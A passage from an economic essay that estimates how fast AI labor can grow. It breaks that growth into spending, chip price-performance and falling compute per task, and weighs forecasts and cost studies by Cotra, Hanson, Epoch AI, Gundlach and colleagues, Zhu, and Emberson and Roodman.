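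MacAskill and Moorhouse are also more optimistic about algorithms in the conservative scenario than in the moderate one. In the moderate scenario, they assume that efficiency keeps its past ratio to physical training compute, with a 5.4-fold gain for every tenfold increase in compute, so slower growth in compute means slower progress in algorithms. Training compute doesn't grow at all in the conservative scenario, so the same ratio would give no algorithmic progress, but they assume that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. One defense is that AI systems would by then be doing as much research as people, so far more labor would go into finding better algorithms. That only helps if researchers can make progress without larger experiments.

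### What is left if compute stops growing

To judge whether ten million is a lot, one needs to know how much growth the argument requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to show that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They use a standard model from growth economics:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent of 0.75 on S means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent of −2.4 on A means that progress gets harder as technology advances. For technology to advance ten times faster for a decade, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow 40% a year, for a total increase of roughly 600-fold. This requirement is then raised to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments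 and equipment that more thinking can't replace.

The following totals extend the conservative scenario to cover flat inference compute and the fourfold rule. Only the ten million figure comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse. All the totals assume that algorithmic efficiency in training improves 2.5-fold a year.

| Inference compute | Research effort after ten years, twofold rule | Research effort after ten years, fourfold rule |
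|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 10 million times | 100,000 times |
| Stays level | 10,000 times | 100 times |

With inference compute doubling, the scenario meets the 10,000-fold requirement under either rule. With constant compute, it barely meets that requirement under the twofold rule and falls short of even the 600-fold requirement under the fourfold rule. A hundredfold increase in AI labor from software alone, or about 58% a year, would still be very large compared with the growth of any human workforce.

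MacAskill and Moorhouse would reply that counting workers understates the gain, because developers can use better algorithms to run smarter models instead of more copies of the same one. They note that exceptional researchers in some fields are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tool use, which Anthropic informally estimated at a further threefold a year. Including these would raise the 25-fold figure to 75-fold. But many of these methods have the model do more computation before it answers, so they can make each task more expensive while improving the result.

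MacAskill defended the narrower claim about numbers in the discussion on LessWrong. He argued that even if AI never became smarter than people, technology would still advance faster, because the quantity of AI research effort would grow much faster than that of human effort. That holds in all four cases in the last table. The web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is more guarded about the trends. It warns that larger training runs may bring smaller improvements in performance and efficiency, and that the recent gains from training models to reason must eventually slow to the pace at which training compute grows.

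## The case that cheaper chips matter most over decades

A dollar bought about a trillion times as much computing in the 2020s as in the 1960s, an improvement of about 58% a year, according to *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021), a review of how people forecast computing power. Neither spending nor algorithmic progress has a record that long, and both may reach limits sooner. Spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever, and each task may require a minimum amount of computation, whatever the algorithm. If spending grew 3% a year, in line with the economy, and algorithms stopped improving, chips that doubled their performance per dollar every two and a half years would supply about 90% of the growth in AI labor.

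### Hanson's growth model

An early version of this argument comes from the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). His simplest model has the production function

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labor includes people and any machines intelligent enough to replace them. A machine worker costs the same price P as an ordinary computer. While P is high, nobody builds machine workers, and cheaper computers mainly make people more productive. Once P has fallen far enough, investors buy machine workers until an extra one earns the same as an extra ordinary computer. From then on, the steady growth rate is

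growth of Y = (growth of A − (α + γ) × growth of P) / (1 − α − β − γ)

Hanson set α to 0.25, β to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. He assumed that general technology improves 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years. Under these assumptions, output grows 4.3% a year before machine workers arrive and 45% a year afterward. Falling computer prices account for about 90% of the faster growth rate.

The number of machine workers grows faster than output because their price keeps falling. In Hanson's equations, spending on machine workers grows 45% a year and their price falls 35%, both continuously compounded, so their number grows at a rate of 80%, which multiplies it by about 2.2 each year. Measured in logs, spending accounts for 56% of this growth and cheaper computers for 44%, but spending grows that fast only because cheaper computers make the whole economy grow. If computers stopped getting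 cheaper, spending and AI labor would each grow about 4% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that investment could sustain rapid growth in AI labor without any progress in chips. They disagree with Hanson because their exponents add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output, and growth through reinvestment can continue indefinitely. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%, and growth through reinvestment alone dies out. He assumed diminishing returns so that growth in the model would settle at a steady rate instead of accelerating forever, and he acknowledges that growth theorists often prefer constant or increasing returns. His model is therefore good evidence that cheaper chips can drive growth for decades, but weak evidence that spending can't do the same.

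He also tried a version in which computers get cheaper because manufacturers learn from making them. To match a halving every two years, the price has to fall by about 46% each time cumulative computer production doubles. In this version, cheaper chips are partly a result of earlier spending, so some of the long-run growth attributed to them is due to that spending.

Hanson noted that hardware as powerful as a human brain would become cheap around 2025 if price trends held. He also projected, from the history of economic growth, that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years at about the same date. Erdil and Besiroglu priced computing equal to their best guess for the brain at about $15,000 in 2023. If that guess is right, the hardware arrived roughly on schedule, but the faster growth has not. In Hanson's model, a computer can do a job as soon as it is cheap enough, and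 the basic version has no separate term for the computation a machine worker needs, though much of what AI has needed since he wrote was better software.

### Cotra's three ceilings

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, forecast the three factors separately and gave each a limit. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with a very large effect on the economy. She calculated the effective compute available for one training run as

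effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Each factor follows a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off. The table combines inputs from *Transformative AI and Compute* and Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's numbers with other forecasters'.

| Factor | Pace | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, $100 billion in 2040 | 1% of the largest economy's yearly output, which grows 3% a year |
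| FLOP per dollar | Doubles every 2.5 years | A million times the 2020 level |
| Algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every 2 to 3 years | A gain of 10- to 100,000-fold |

Cotra based the spending limit on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US output over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Her limit on algorithmic progress varies across her several guesses about how much compute a transformative model would need. If it needs little, she reasoned, today's algorithms are already close to the best possible and have less room to improve.

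These ceilings change whether spending or cheaper chips contribute more. Between 2025 and 2040, spending grows 100-fold and FLOP per dollar about 64-fold. Between 2040 and 2100, spending grows only about 22-fold, mostly because the economy itself grows, while FLOP per dollar can still rise about 4,000-fold. These totals are calculated from Cotra's inputs, starting from US output of $20 trillion in 2019. At the pace she assumed, algorithmic progress would reach a tenfold ceiling in 7 to 10 years and a 100,000-fold ceiling in 33 to 50 years.

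Her forecast is for a single training run, so its spending limit doesn't apply to total spending on chips worldwide. But the price of computing matters as much for running AI workers as for training them.

### How the forecast has held up

Cotra warned that her estimates were "very much in flux", and her estimate for algorithms turned out to be far too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviews her estimates and draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison, which used data from Epoch AI. She came close on the growth of spending and of FLOP per dollar. But she expected training algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and they improved about 200%, roughly four times as fast in log terms.

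Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching an old classifier was an easy task with little room for improvement, while frontier AI had much more. Cotra also lowered the study's rate of improvement, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet.

This error affects the ceilings too. At a threefold gain each year from 2020, algorithms would have passed a tenfold ceiling by about 2022 and would reach even the 100,000-fold one around 2030. Either the ceilings are too low or algorithmic progress will slow down soon, which would strengthen the case for chips. Gains on today's language models can't show which is right, because the ceilings refer to training a transformative model.

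Cotra's growth rate for chips was about right, but her starting level was too low. In 2022 she listed three corrections, which Hadshar quotes. Only the first reflected progress in hardware. A newer Nvidia chip, the A100, offered two to three times as much performance per dollar as the one she had used. The other two were that large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had assumed, and that developers were using about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together, the corrections raise her starting level 6- to 14-fold, which equals six to nine years of progress at her growth rate.

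Other forecasters did worse. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. Hadshar reports that some of them had unknowingly used outdated data and predicted future prices higher than those already available. The superforecasters also had to forecast the retail price of general computing, which leaves out some gains specific to AI chips.

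### Measuring the performance of chips per dollar

Cotra's forecast needed a price series for AI chips that nobody had yet compiled. Epoch AI now has one for 2023 to 2025. For each quarter it calculates

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold / total spent on them

The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese company Cambricon, and gives more weight to chips that bring in more revenue. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak operations per second, as listed in its specifications, by the number of bits in each number it works with. It uses one typical purchase price for each chip except the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. All prices are adjusted for inflation.

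Fitting an exponential trend to the twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. Three years of data, with one large change of chip generation, are not enough to establish a long-run rate.

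Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 30% to 37% a year. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and measures their speed in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much more precise than most AI work now needs. The new series measures what buyers got for their money, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier estimates. The top of the older range lies just inside the new interval.

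Over decades the difference matters a great deal. Thirty years at 30% is a 2,600-fold improvement, whereas thirty years at 49% is about 157,000-fold.

Comparing individual chips supports the lower rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, which also works out at 49% a year. But most of that gain came between 2016 and 2020, when performance per dollar rose roughly eight- to tenfold and Nvidia added circuits built for the matrix multiplications that neural networks use. The GB300 offers only about 3.7 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, a 2020 chip, did in early 2023. Over the five years between the two releases, this is about 30% a year, or a few points more after allowing for inflation before 2023. Thirty to 35% a year is therefore a safer rate to extend over decades than 49%.

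The series also counts only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server, the building or the electricity. And because the series uses peak speed, it can greatly overstate how much more work per dollar a new chip does if the chip calculates twice as fast but moves data no faster.

### Gains that can repeat

In 2020 Cotra listed foreseeable improvements that multiply to about 144-fold over roughly twenty years. The table sets them beside Epoch AI's series.

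| Source of the gain | Cotra's estimate | Counted in Epoch AI's series | Can it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better manufacturing | 3-fold | Yes | Yes, but each step gets harder |
| Designs that spend less on moving data | About 3-fold | Only where peak speed per dollar rises | Only until other costs dominate |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | About 2-fold | Mostly not | A few more times at most |
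| Larger scale, longer use and design costs spread over more chips | 8-fold | Partly | No |
| Lower seller margins | No separate estimate | When prices fall or buyers switch sellers | No |

Only manufacturing has improved repeatedly for decades, by fitting more transistors onto each chip, and Cotra expected just a threefold gain from it, or 22% of the total in log terms. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the speed of general-purpose processors stopped keeping pace with transistor counts around 2005. AI kept improving faster because it moved to specialized chips. Designers can still tailor chips more closely to neural networks, but a chip that already uses most of its circuits for the operations those networks need has little left to gain.

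Lower precision means storing each number in fewer bits. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers lets a chip do about twice as many operations with similar circuits. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so it doesn't count this doubling. Buyers whose models still work well with less precise numbers therefore gain more than the measured 49% a year. But each number needs at least one bit, so developers can halve an 8-bit model's precision at most three more times, and accuracy will probably suffer before that.

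In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. Part of that gap exists because Google doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Even if everyone could buy chips at Google's cost, the one-time gain would equal little more than two years of progress at 49% a year.

A shift toward such in-house chips doesn't explain the recent growth, though. Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100, H200, GB200 and GB300) improved about 2.8-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.5-fold for all chips.

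The 8-fold entry in the table is unusual because some of it would come only if chips stopped improving. Owners could then use each chip for longer, and chipmakers could spread the cost of a design over more years of sales. Cotra allowed a factor of two for each of these effects and another factor of two for larger scale and more intense optimization. The cost of computing would therefore keep falling for some years after chips stopped improving.

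### Rising rents in 2026

The strongest recent evidence against relying on cheaper chips is that hourly rents for AI chips rose about 30% in 2026. A shortage of memory chips also pushed up the cost of the hardware.

Hanson's model has a formula for what rents should do:

yearly rent = P × (interest rate + yearly rate at which P falls)

The rent on a computer has to cover interest on its purchase price and the value it loses as cheaper computers appear. If computing gets 33% cheaper each year (a 49% gain in performance per dollar) and interest is 10%, a year's rent comes to about half the purchase price. The formula uses a continuously compounded rate, so a 33% fall counts as 40%. As long as the interest rate and the pace of improvement stay constant, rents fall as fast as purchase prices.

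Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, but Hanson assumes that buyers can get new computers instantly. When demand rises faster than builders can add capacity, users compete for existing chips, and rents rise even if the newest chips offer more performance per dollar. If rents rose 30% over a year in which performance per dollar improved 49%, they would end the year at almost twice the level Hanson's formula predicts.

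The memory shortage, by contrast, raises the cost of new computing as well as delaying it, because AI chips contain fast memory and their servers contain more. Epoch AI's series wouldn't show this increase because it ends in 2025, excludes the rest of the server and keeps the same price for most chips once they are on sale. Its 49% figure therefore can't show whether purchase price-performance kept improving in 2026.

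High rents should be temporary, because they make it more profitable to buy chips and build data centers. Memory makers also have a reason to expand. For rents to keep rising over decades, demand would have to keep growing faster than supply despite producers' efforts to catch up. The events of 2026 are good evidence against counting on cheaper computing over the next year or two, but weak evidence about the next thirty years.

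### How far chips can still improve

Physical limits are a more serious problem for a claim about decades. Cotra's 144-fold gain was her estimate of how much foreseeable advances could still improve silicon chips. An improvement of 49% a year from 2020 would reach that limit by about 2033, and a doubling every two and a half years would reach it by about 2038. She admitted she hadn't consulted hardware experts and called her hardware price forecasts the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken".

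Energy sets a firmer limit, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, known as Landauer's limit. OpenAI's data centers used about 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At an H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, each operation used roughly 200 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. The real room for improvement is much smaller, because a single operation erases many bits and the chip also has to move data.

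This limit applies to energy use rather than price, so chips could in principle keep getting cheaper after they stopped getting more efficient. But electricity, cooling and buildings would then make up a growing share of the cost of AI labor. OpenAI's computing per watt grew about 34% a year between 2023 and 2025. If that growth stopped, each additional AI worker would need as much power as the last, even if chips were free.

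Cotra nevertheless set her ceiling at a million-fold gain, because she expected new kinds of hardware to replace today's silicon chips. She thought optical computing, which processes information with light, was the nearest candidate. Three-dimensional circuits, quantum computing and reversible computing, which avoids Landauer's limit by not erasing information, seemed further off to her. Some of the superforecasters made the same argument, while others expected physical limits to slow progress with nothing ready to replace silicon. A million-fold gain from the 2020 level would take 35 years at 49% a year, or 50 years at Cotra's own pace. About 7,000-fold of that gain would have to come on top of the improvements she could foresee.

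## How fast the compute needed for a task is falling

Published estimates of compute per unit of work differ more than those of any other factor in AI labor. *The plunging price of thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) puts the fall in price at only about 1.7-fold a year since the start of 2025. Over five years, the first rate compounds to about 370,000-fold and the second to less than 15-fold.

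Much of the gap arises because the studies measure different things. What a customer pays for a task is

price of a task = tokens per task × compute per token × price of compute × markup

The first two terms multiply to c, the compute needed for a task in the labor identity. Cheaper chips and lower markups reduce the price of a task without reducing c. Emberson and Roodman's figure includes all four terms, while Zhu's leaves out tokens per task. Studies of training measure the resources needed to train a model rather than to perform a task.

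### Price cuts on an unchanged model

On July 30, 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80%. Luna had cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder, and now costs $0.20 and $1.20. Willison (2026) noted on his software blog that OpenAI credited a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with making the family cheaper to run by finding calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run in parallel.

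Skipping calculations lowers the number of operations per token. Running calculations in parallel keeps chips busier, which lowers c only if c is measured in peak chip capacity. A company can also cut prices by accepting a lower profit margin, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fivefold price cut came from each of these three changes.

The newsletter Latent Space pointed out that Luna now matched the benchmark score of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's flagship of about four months earlier, at roughly one-thirteenth of the token price. The July price cut accounts for almost two thirds of that fall in log terms, and at Luna's original price the difference was only 2.5-fold. Extrapolating the whole fall to a year would give about 2,000-fold, which shows that a single pair of models is a poor basis for estimating a trend.

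### Price per token and price per task

Early estimates mostly tracked the price per token. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and various performance levels, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The fastest falls came in the most recent year of data, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

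Token prices are a misleading measure of the cost of a task when the number of tokens per task changes. Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, so a task can be expensive even when each token is cheap. Agents repeatedly feed the same growing context back into the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use on coding tasks varied widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not lead to higher success rates.

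Zhu made the most detailed estimate of the price per token, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability score for each model based on 4,605 benchmark results. The main regression is

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how prices change when capability is held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026, these prices fell by about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is a continuously compounded rate of 0.51 a year. Other ways of handling errors in the capability scores, and a different set of benchmarks, give annual falls between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold.

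If the index had followed each model's own price, it would have fallen only 7% a year. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable than existing ones but cost about the same. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

Zhu gives every listing equal weight, whereas a cost-conscious buyer would choose the cheapest suitable model. Buyers' preference for cheaper models explains only part of the difference from the 13-fold estimate. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell 1.6-fold a year, and among those above the 75th percentile it fell 2.3-fold. Weighting models by use has a larger effect. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, the annual fall was about 7-fold with equal weights and about 22-fold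 when Zhu weighted models by the tokens customers used. Such a small sample from one marketplace can't establish the rate for the whole market, but it shows that equal weights can greatly understate the fall.

The number of tokens used per task may explain more of the difference, because a price per token doesn't reflect the saving when a newer model reaches the same score with fewer tokens. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the result reported in the first version. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether the price per task rose or fell, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data. They therefore neither support nor contradict the 13-fold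 figure.

### The 13-fold fall

Emberson and Roodman accounted for both the number of tokens each model used and their price. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of their report, lists the five benchmarks they used: competition math, harder math problems from FrontierMath, PhD-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and puzzles from an unfamiliar game. For each score, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, and estimated that this lowest cost fell by an average of 47% a quarter.

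In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could answer about 81% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 per question. The cost had fallen 725-fold, or at least 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average across benchmarks and dates. Costs fell by 50% to 52% a quarter in math, or 16- to 19-fold a year, and by 39% to 43% a quarter in the games, or 7- to 9.5-fold a year.

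The age of a capability matters even more. On average, the cost of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. The next table converts these rates to yearly ones and divides them by 1.49, Epoch AI's average yearly gain in chip performance per dollar since 2023. The report does not include either calculation.

| Age of the capability | Fall in cost per quarter | Fall in cost per year | Yearly fall without cheaper chips |
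|---|---|---|---|
| New | 66% | 75-fold | 50-fold |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 8.7-fold |
| Two years old | 32% | 4.7-fold | 3.1-fold |

One possible explanation, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors catch up and engineers make it cheaper. Emberson and Roodman did not test this. If it is right, part of the rapid early fall in prices came from shrinking markups. Developers trying to reach a new level also probably worry less about cost than those who match it later, in which case the early fall includes real savings in compute. The slowdown is clear in only three of the five benchmarks.

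Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their figures as exact, because they have only three years of data and several reasonable ways to average them. Buyers also save less than the estimate implies, because few switch to the cheapest model every time a new one comes out. Still, Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman consider it indisputable that prices have fallen very fast. In log terms, prices have fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing did between 1940 and 2001.

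### How Gundlach and colleagues isolated algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues also priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available token prices. For each benchmark they fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, log(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small gain in score can take a large increase in compute. β₂ is the yearly change in log price at a constant score. The analysis excludes any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, because a buyer looking for value would have no reason to choose it.

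Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME math competition (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, they fell 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate uses 13 observations and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

To remove the effect of changing markups, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with only open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to hardware costs. Prices fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME. Dividing by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware left yearly falls of 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) and 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9). They attribute the rest to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and model designs.

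Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware correction. They assume that hardware costs fall 30% a year, but the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which means costs fall 23%. Dividing by 1.3 instead gives an estimate of 3.5- to 3.6-fold, and using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% gives 3.1-fold. All three corrections are consistent with the estimate of roughly threefold.

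The estimate depends more on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, not just those offering the best value, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the gain from hardware alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers prioritize other things, such as speed, so the average model is a poor guide to what is technically possible. That is a fair reply for AI labor, because a company that wants many workers of a given ability can choose the cheapest model that qualifies. But picking the best performers on one benchmark also favors models trained for that benchmark.

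They also compare their result with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain from better models between 2023 and 2025. If that is the total gain over two years, it works out to about 1.8-fold a year, well below their own estimate.

Like Emberson and Roodman, Gundlach and colleagues found that the rate of decline varied widely with the level of performance. The price of achieving the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A single rate therefore does not show that prices fall quickly for recently achieved abilities and slowly for abilities that are already cheap.

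### Gains in training and gains in running

Other estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given quality. Tadepalli considers inference efficiency the ideal measure, but gives it half the weight in a combined estimate and divides the other half equally among three training measures. One of the three is for image classifiers, where the compute needed for training halves every nine months. This is a 2.5-fold gain a year, with a 95% interval from 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

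In separate work, Gundlach's group arrived at a much lower estimate. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and attributed a factor of 2,700 to changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. That leaves a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, for gains available at any size.

The third training measure is for pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Tadepalli notes that its rate is close to the 3.2-fold gain in inference. If we take the pretraining rate as threefold, the weighted average of all four rates, calculated in logs, is about 2.5-fold a year.

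The similarity between the pretraining and inference rates is partly a coincidence. The compute needed to run a model falls only with the square root of its training compute, so a threefold saving in training would reduce it only about 1.7-fold. To reach 3.2-fold, developers need another 1.9-fold gain from other sources. For example, they can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, or use a mixture-of-experts design, which runs only part of the network for each token. They can also train models to give shorter answers and write more efficient software for running them.

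Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided relying on any single test by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability approaches and passes that difficulty. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. The paper's estimate of algorithmic progress in training is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

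On their scale, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model that OpenAI released the following year, has 1.66. By then the best models were more capable, as the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67).

### Breaking down the 13-fold fall

Only the part of the 13-fold fall that comes from using less compute belongs in the labor identity. Dividing by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chips leaves 8.7-fold. We can roughly estimate the contribution of falling markups by dividing the price fall that Gundlach and colleagues found for all models by the fall they found for open-weight models. This gives 1.15-fold on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on AIME, with a geometric mean of 1.7. Dividing 8.7 by 1.7 leaves 5.1-fold, of which algorithms account for 3.2-fold if the open-weight estimate from Gundlach and colleagues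 is right.

| Source of the fall | Yearly factor | What remains | Log share of the 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.49 | 8.7-fold | 16% |
| Lower markups | 1.7 | 5.1-fold | 21% |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 1.6-fold | 45% |
| Benchmark-specific training and differences in method | 1.6 | – | 18% |

This is an illustration rather than a measurement. It applies results from two benchmarks over 20 months to five benchmarks over about three years. The final row is whatever the other rows leave unexplained. The algorithms row probably includes some benchmark-specific training as well, since developers of open-weight models also want high scores.

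Training a model for a particular test lowers the cost of a good score without lowering the cost of useful work. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested. On those six, scores varied with the model's year in ways that general capability did not explain, which could happen if test questions had leaked into the training data. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the yearly log decline in price from 0.75 to 0.35 under a standard correction for measurement error. In Zhu's main estimate, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. Models from different years also differ in other ways, so leaked questions may not be the whole explanation.

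If benchmark-specific training caused half of the 5.1-fold gain in log terms, algorithms would account for only 2.3-fold a year. A correction this large can't be ruled out, although Zhu's result concerns prices per token rather than per task.

The chip correction may be too small because it relies on peak speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in agentic inference capacity at 4.6-fold and growth in 8-bit operations at 2.6-fold. If that gap had held in every year since 2023, cheaper hardware would explain about 2.6-fold of the yearly fall in cost instead of 1.49-fold. Removing the effect of lower markups as well would leave only 2.9-fold for algorithms and benchmark-specific training together.

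A threefold yearly fall in compute per task is therefore a reasonable central estimate for an established ability. Twofold and fivefold are both plausible.

### Why the best models keep getting more expensive

Prices fall at a fixed score, but the cost of running whichever model holds the record rises 3- to 18-fold a year on the three benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied. They explain that if, for example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

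In July 2026, The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $2.75 per benchmark task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost as well at $1.04. Luna cost $0.21 even before its price cut. Among models available at the same time, a small gain in top performance can therefore nearly triple the cost.

The share of progress that depends on spending more per task varies by benchmark. When Gundlach and colleagues controlled for the price of the run, progress over time among the best-value models was about half as fast on GPQA Diamond, but only 15% to 20% slower on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

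gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) recounts a debate over whether these high costs last, between the philosopher Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI. Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers, improves them mainly by getting them to think longer and use tools more often. A developer pays for a larger training run once, but someone has to pay for longer thinking on every task. New abilities gained this way would therefore stay expensive to use.

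Denain replied with FrontierMath results in which one model matched another's score with far less reasoning. If later models can learn to skip most of the steps that earlier ones needed, a new ability will take a lot of compute only at first.

The evidence favors Denain's view of what happens after a model first gains an ability. If the compute needed for a task falls threefold a year and chips improve 1.5-fold, the cost of a fixed result falls 4.5-fold a year. A result that costs three times as much as last year's best would then fall to that price in about nine months, and one that costs 18 times as much would take just under two years. If costs fell 13-fold a year, which is Emberson and Roodman's rate, the first would take about five months and the second about 14.

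But Ord's concern still applies to anyone who always needs the best model, because they move to a new, more expensive model before the old one has become cheap. Ord's argument would also be stronger for abilities that depend on a long search through possibilities, because a model can't always learn a shortcut. Math and science questions with known answers are probably among the easier tasks to learn shortcuts for.

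Costs can also rise because models take on longer tasks. If an agent uses ten times as much compute on a job that takes a person ten hours as on one that takes an hour, its compute per hour of human work is the same. Longer tasks can't explain the 3- to 18-fold rise, because the benchmark questions stayed the same, but they do mean that the rise may not carry over to long projects. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier's yearly gain in capability corresponds to a roughly 7.6-fold increase in the length of tasks that models can do. If the cost of the longest feasible task grew by less than that each year, an hour's worth of frontier work would be getting cheaper.

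### The figures for the labor identity

For a worker of fixed ability, c should fall about threefold a year. Multiplying this by the running example's 1.7-fold growth in spending and 1.5-fold gain in chips gives the 7.7-fold yearly growth in AI labor stated at the start. If c fell twofold a year instead, AI labor would grow about 5-fold, and if it fell fivefold, about 13-fold.

The compute needed should fall faster for an ability that only the latest models have. Emberson and Roodman's figures imply that the cost of today's best performance will fall much more than threefold over the next year, even without cheaper chips. A projection of the number of AI workers as good as today's best model should therefore start with a faster rate and lower it toward threefold a year over about two years. The right starting rate is hard to judge because nobody has separated how much of the early fall in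 cost comes from lower markups and how much from lower compute.

If a worker is defined as the best model available each year, the compute needed per task, c, rises instead. If markups stay the same and chips improve 1.5-fold, a 3- to 18-fold increase in price means each task takes 4.5 to 27 times as much compute. With spending growing 1.7-fold, the number of such workers would shrink by 43% to 91% a year, at least on benchmark questions like these. The same chips could still run a growing number of workers as good as last year's best.

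## How much further spending can rise

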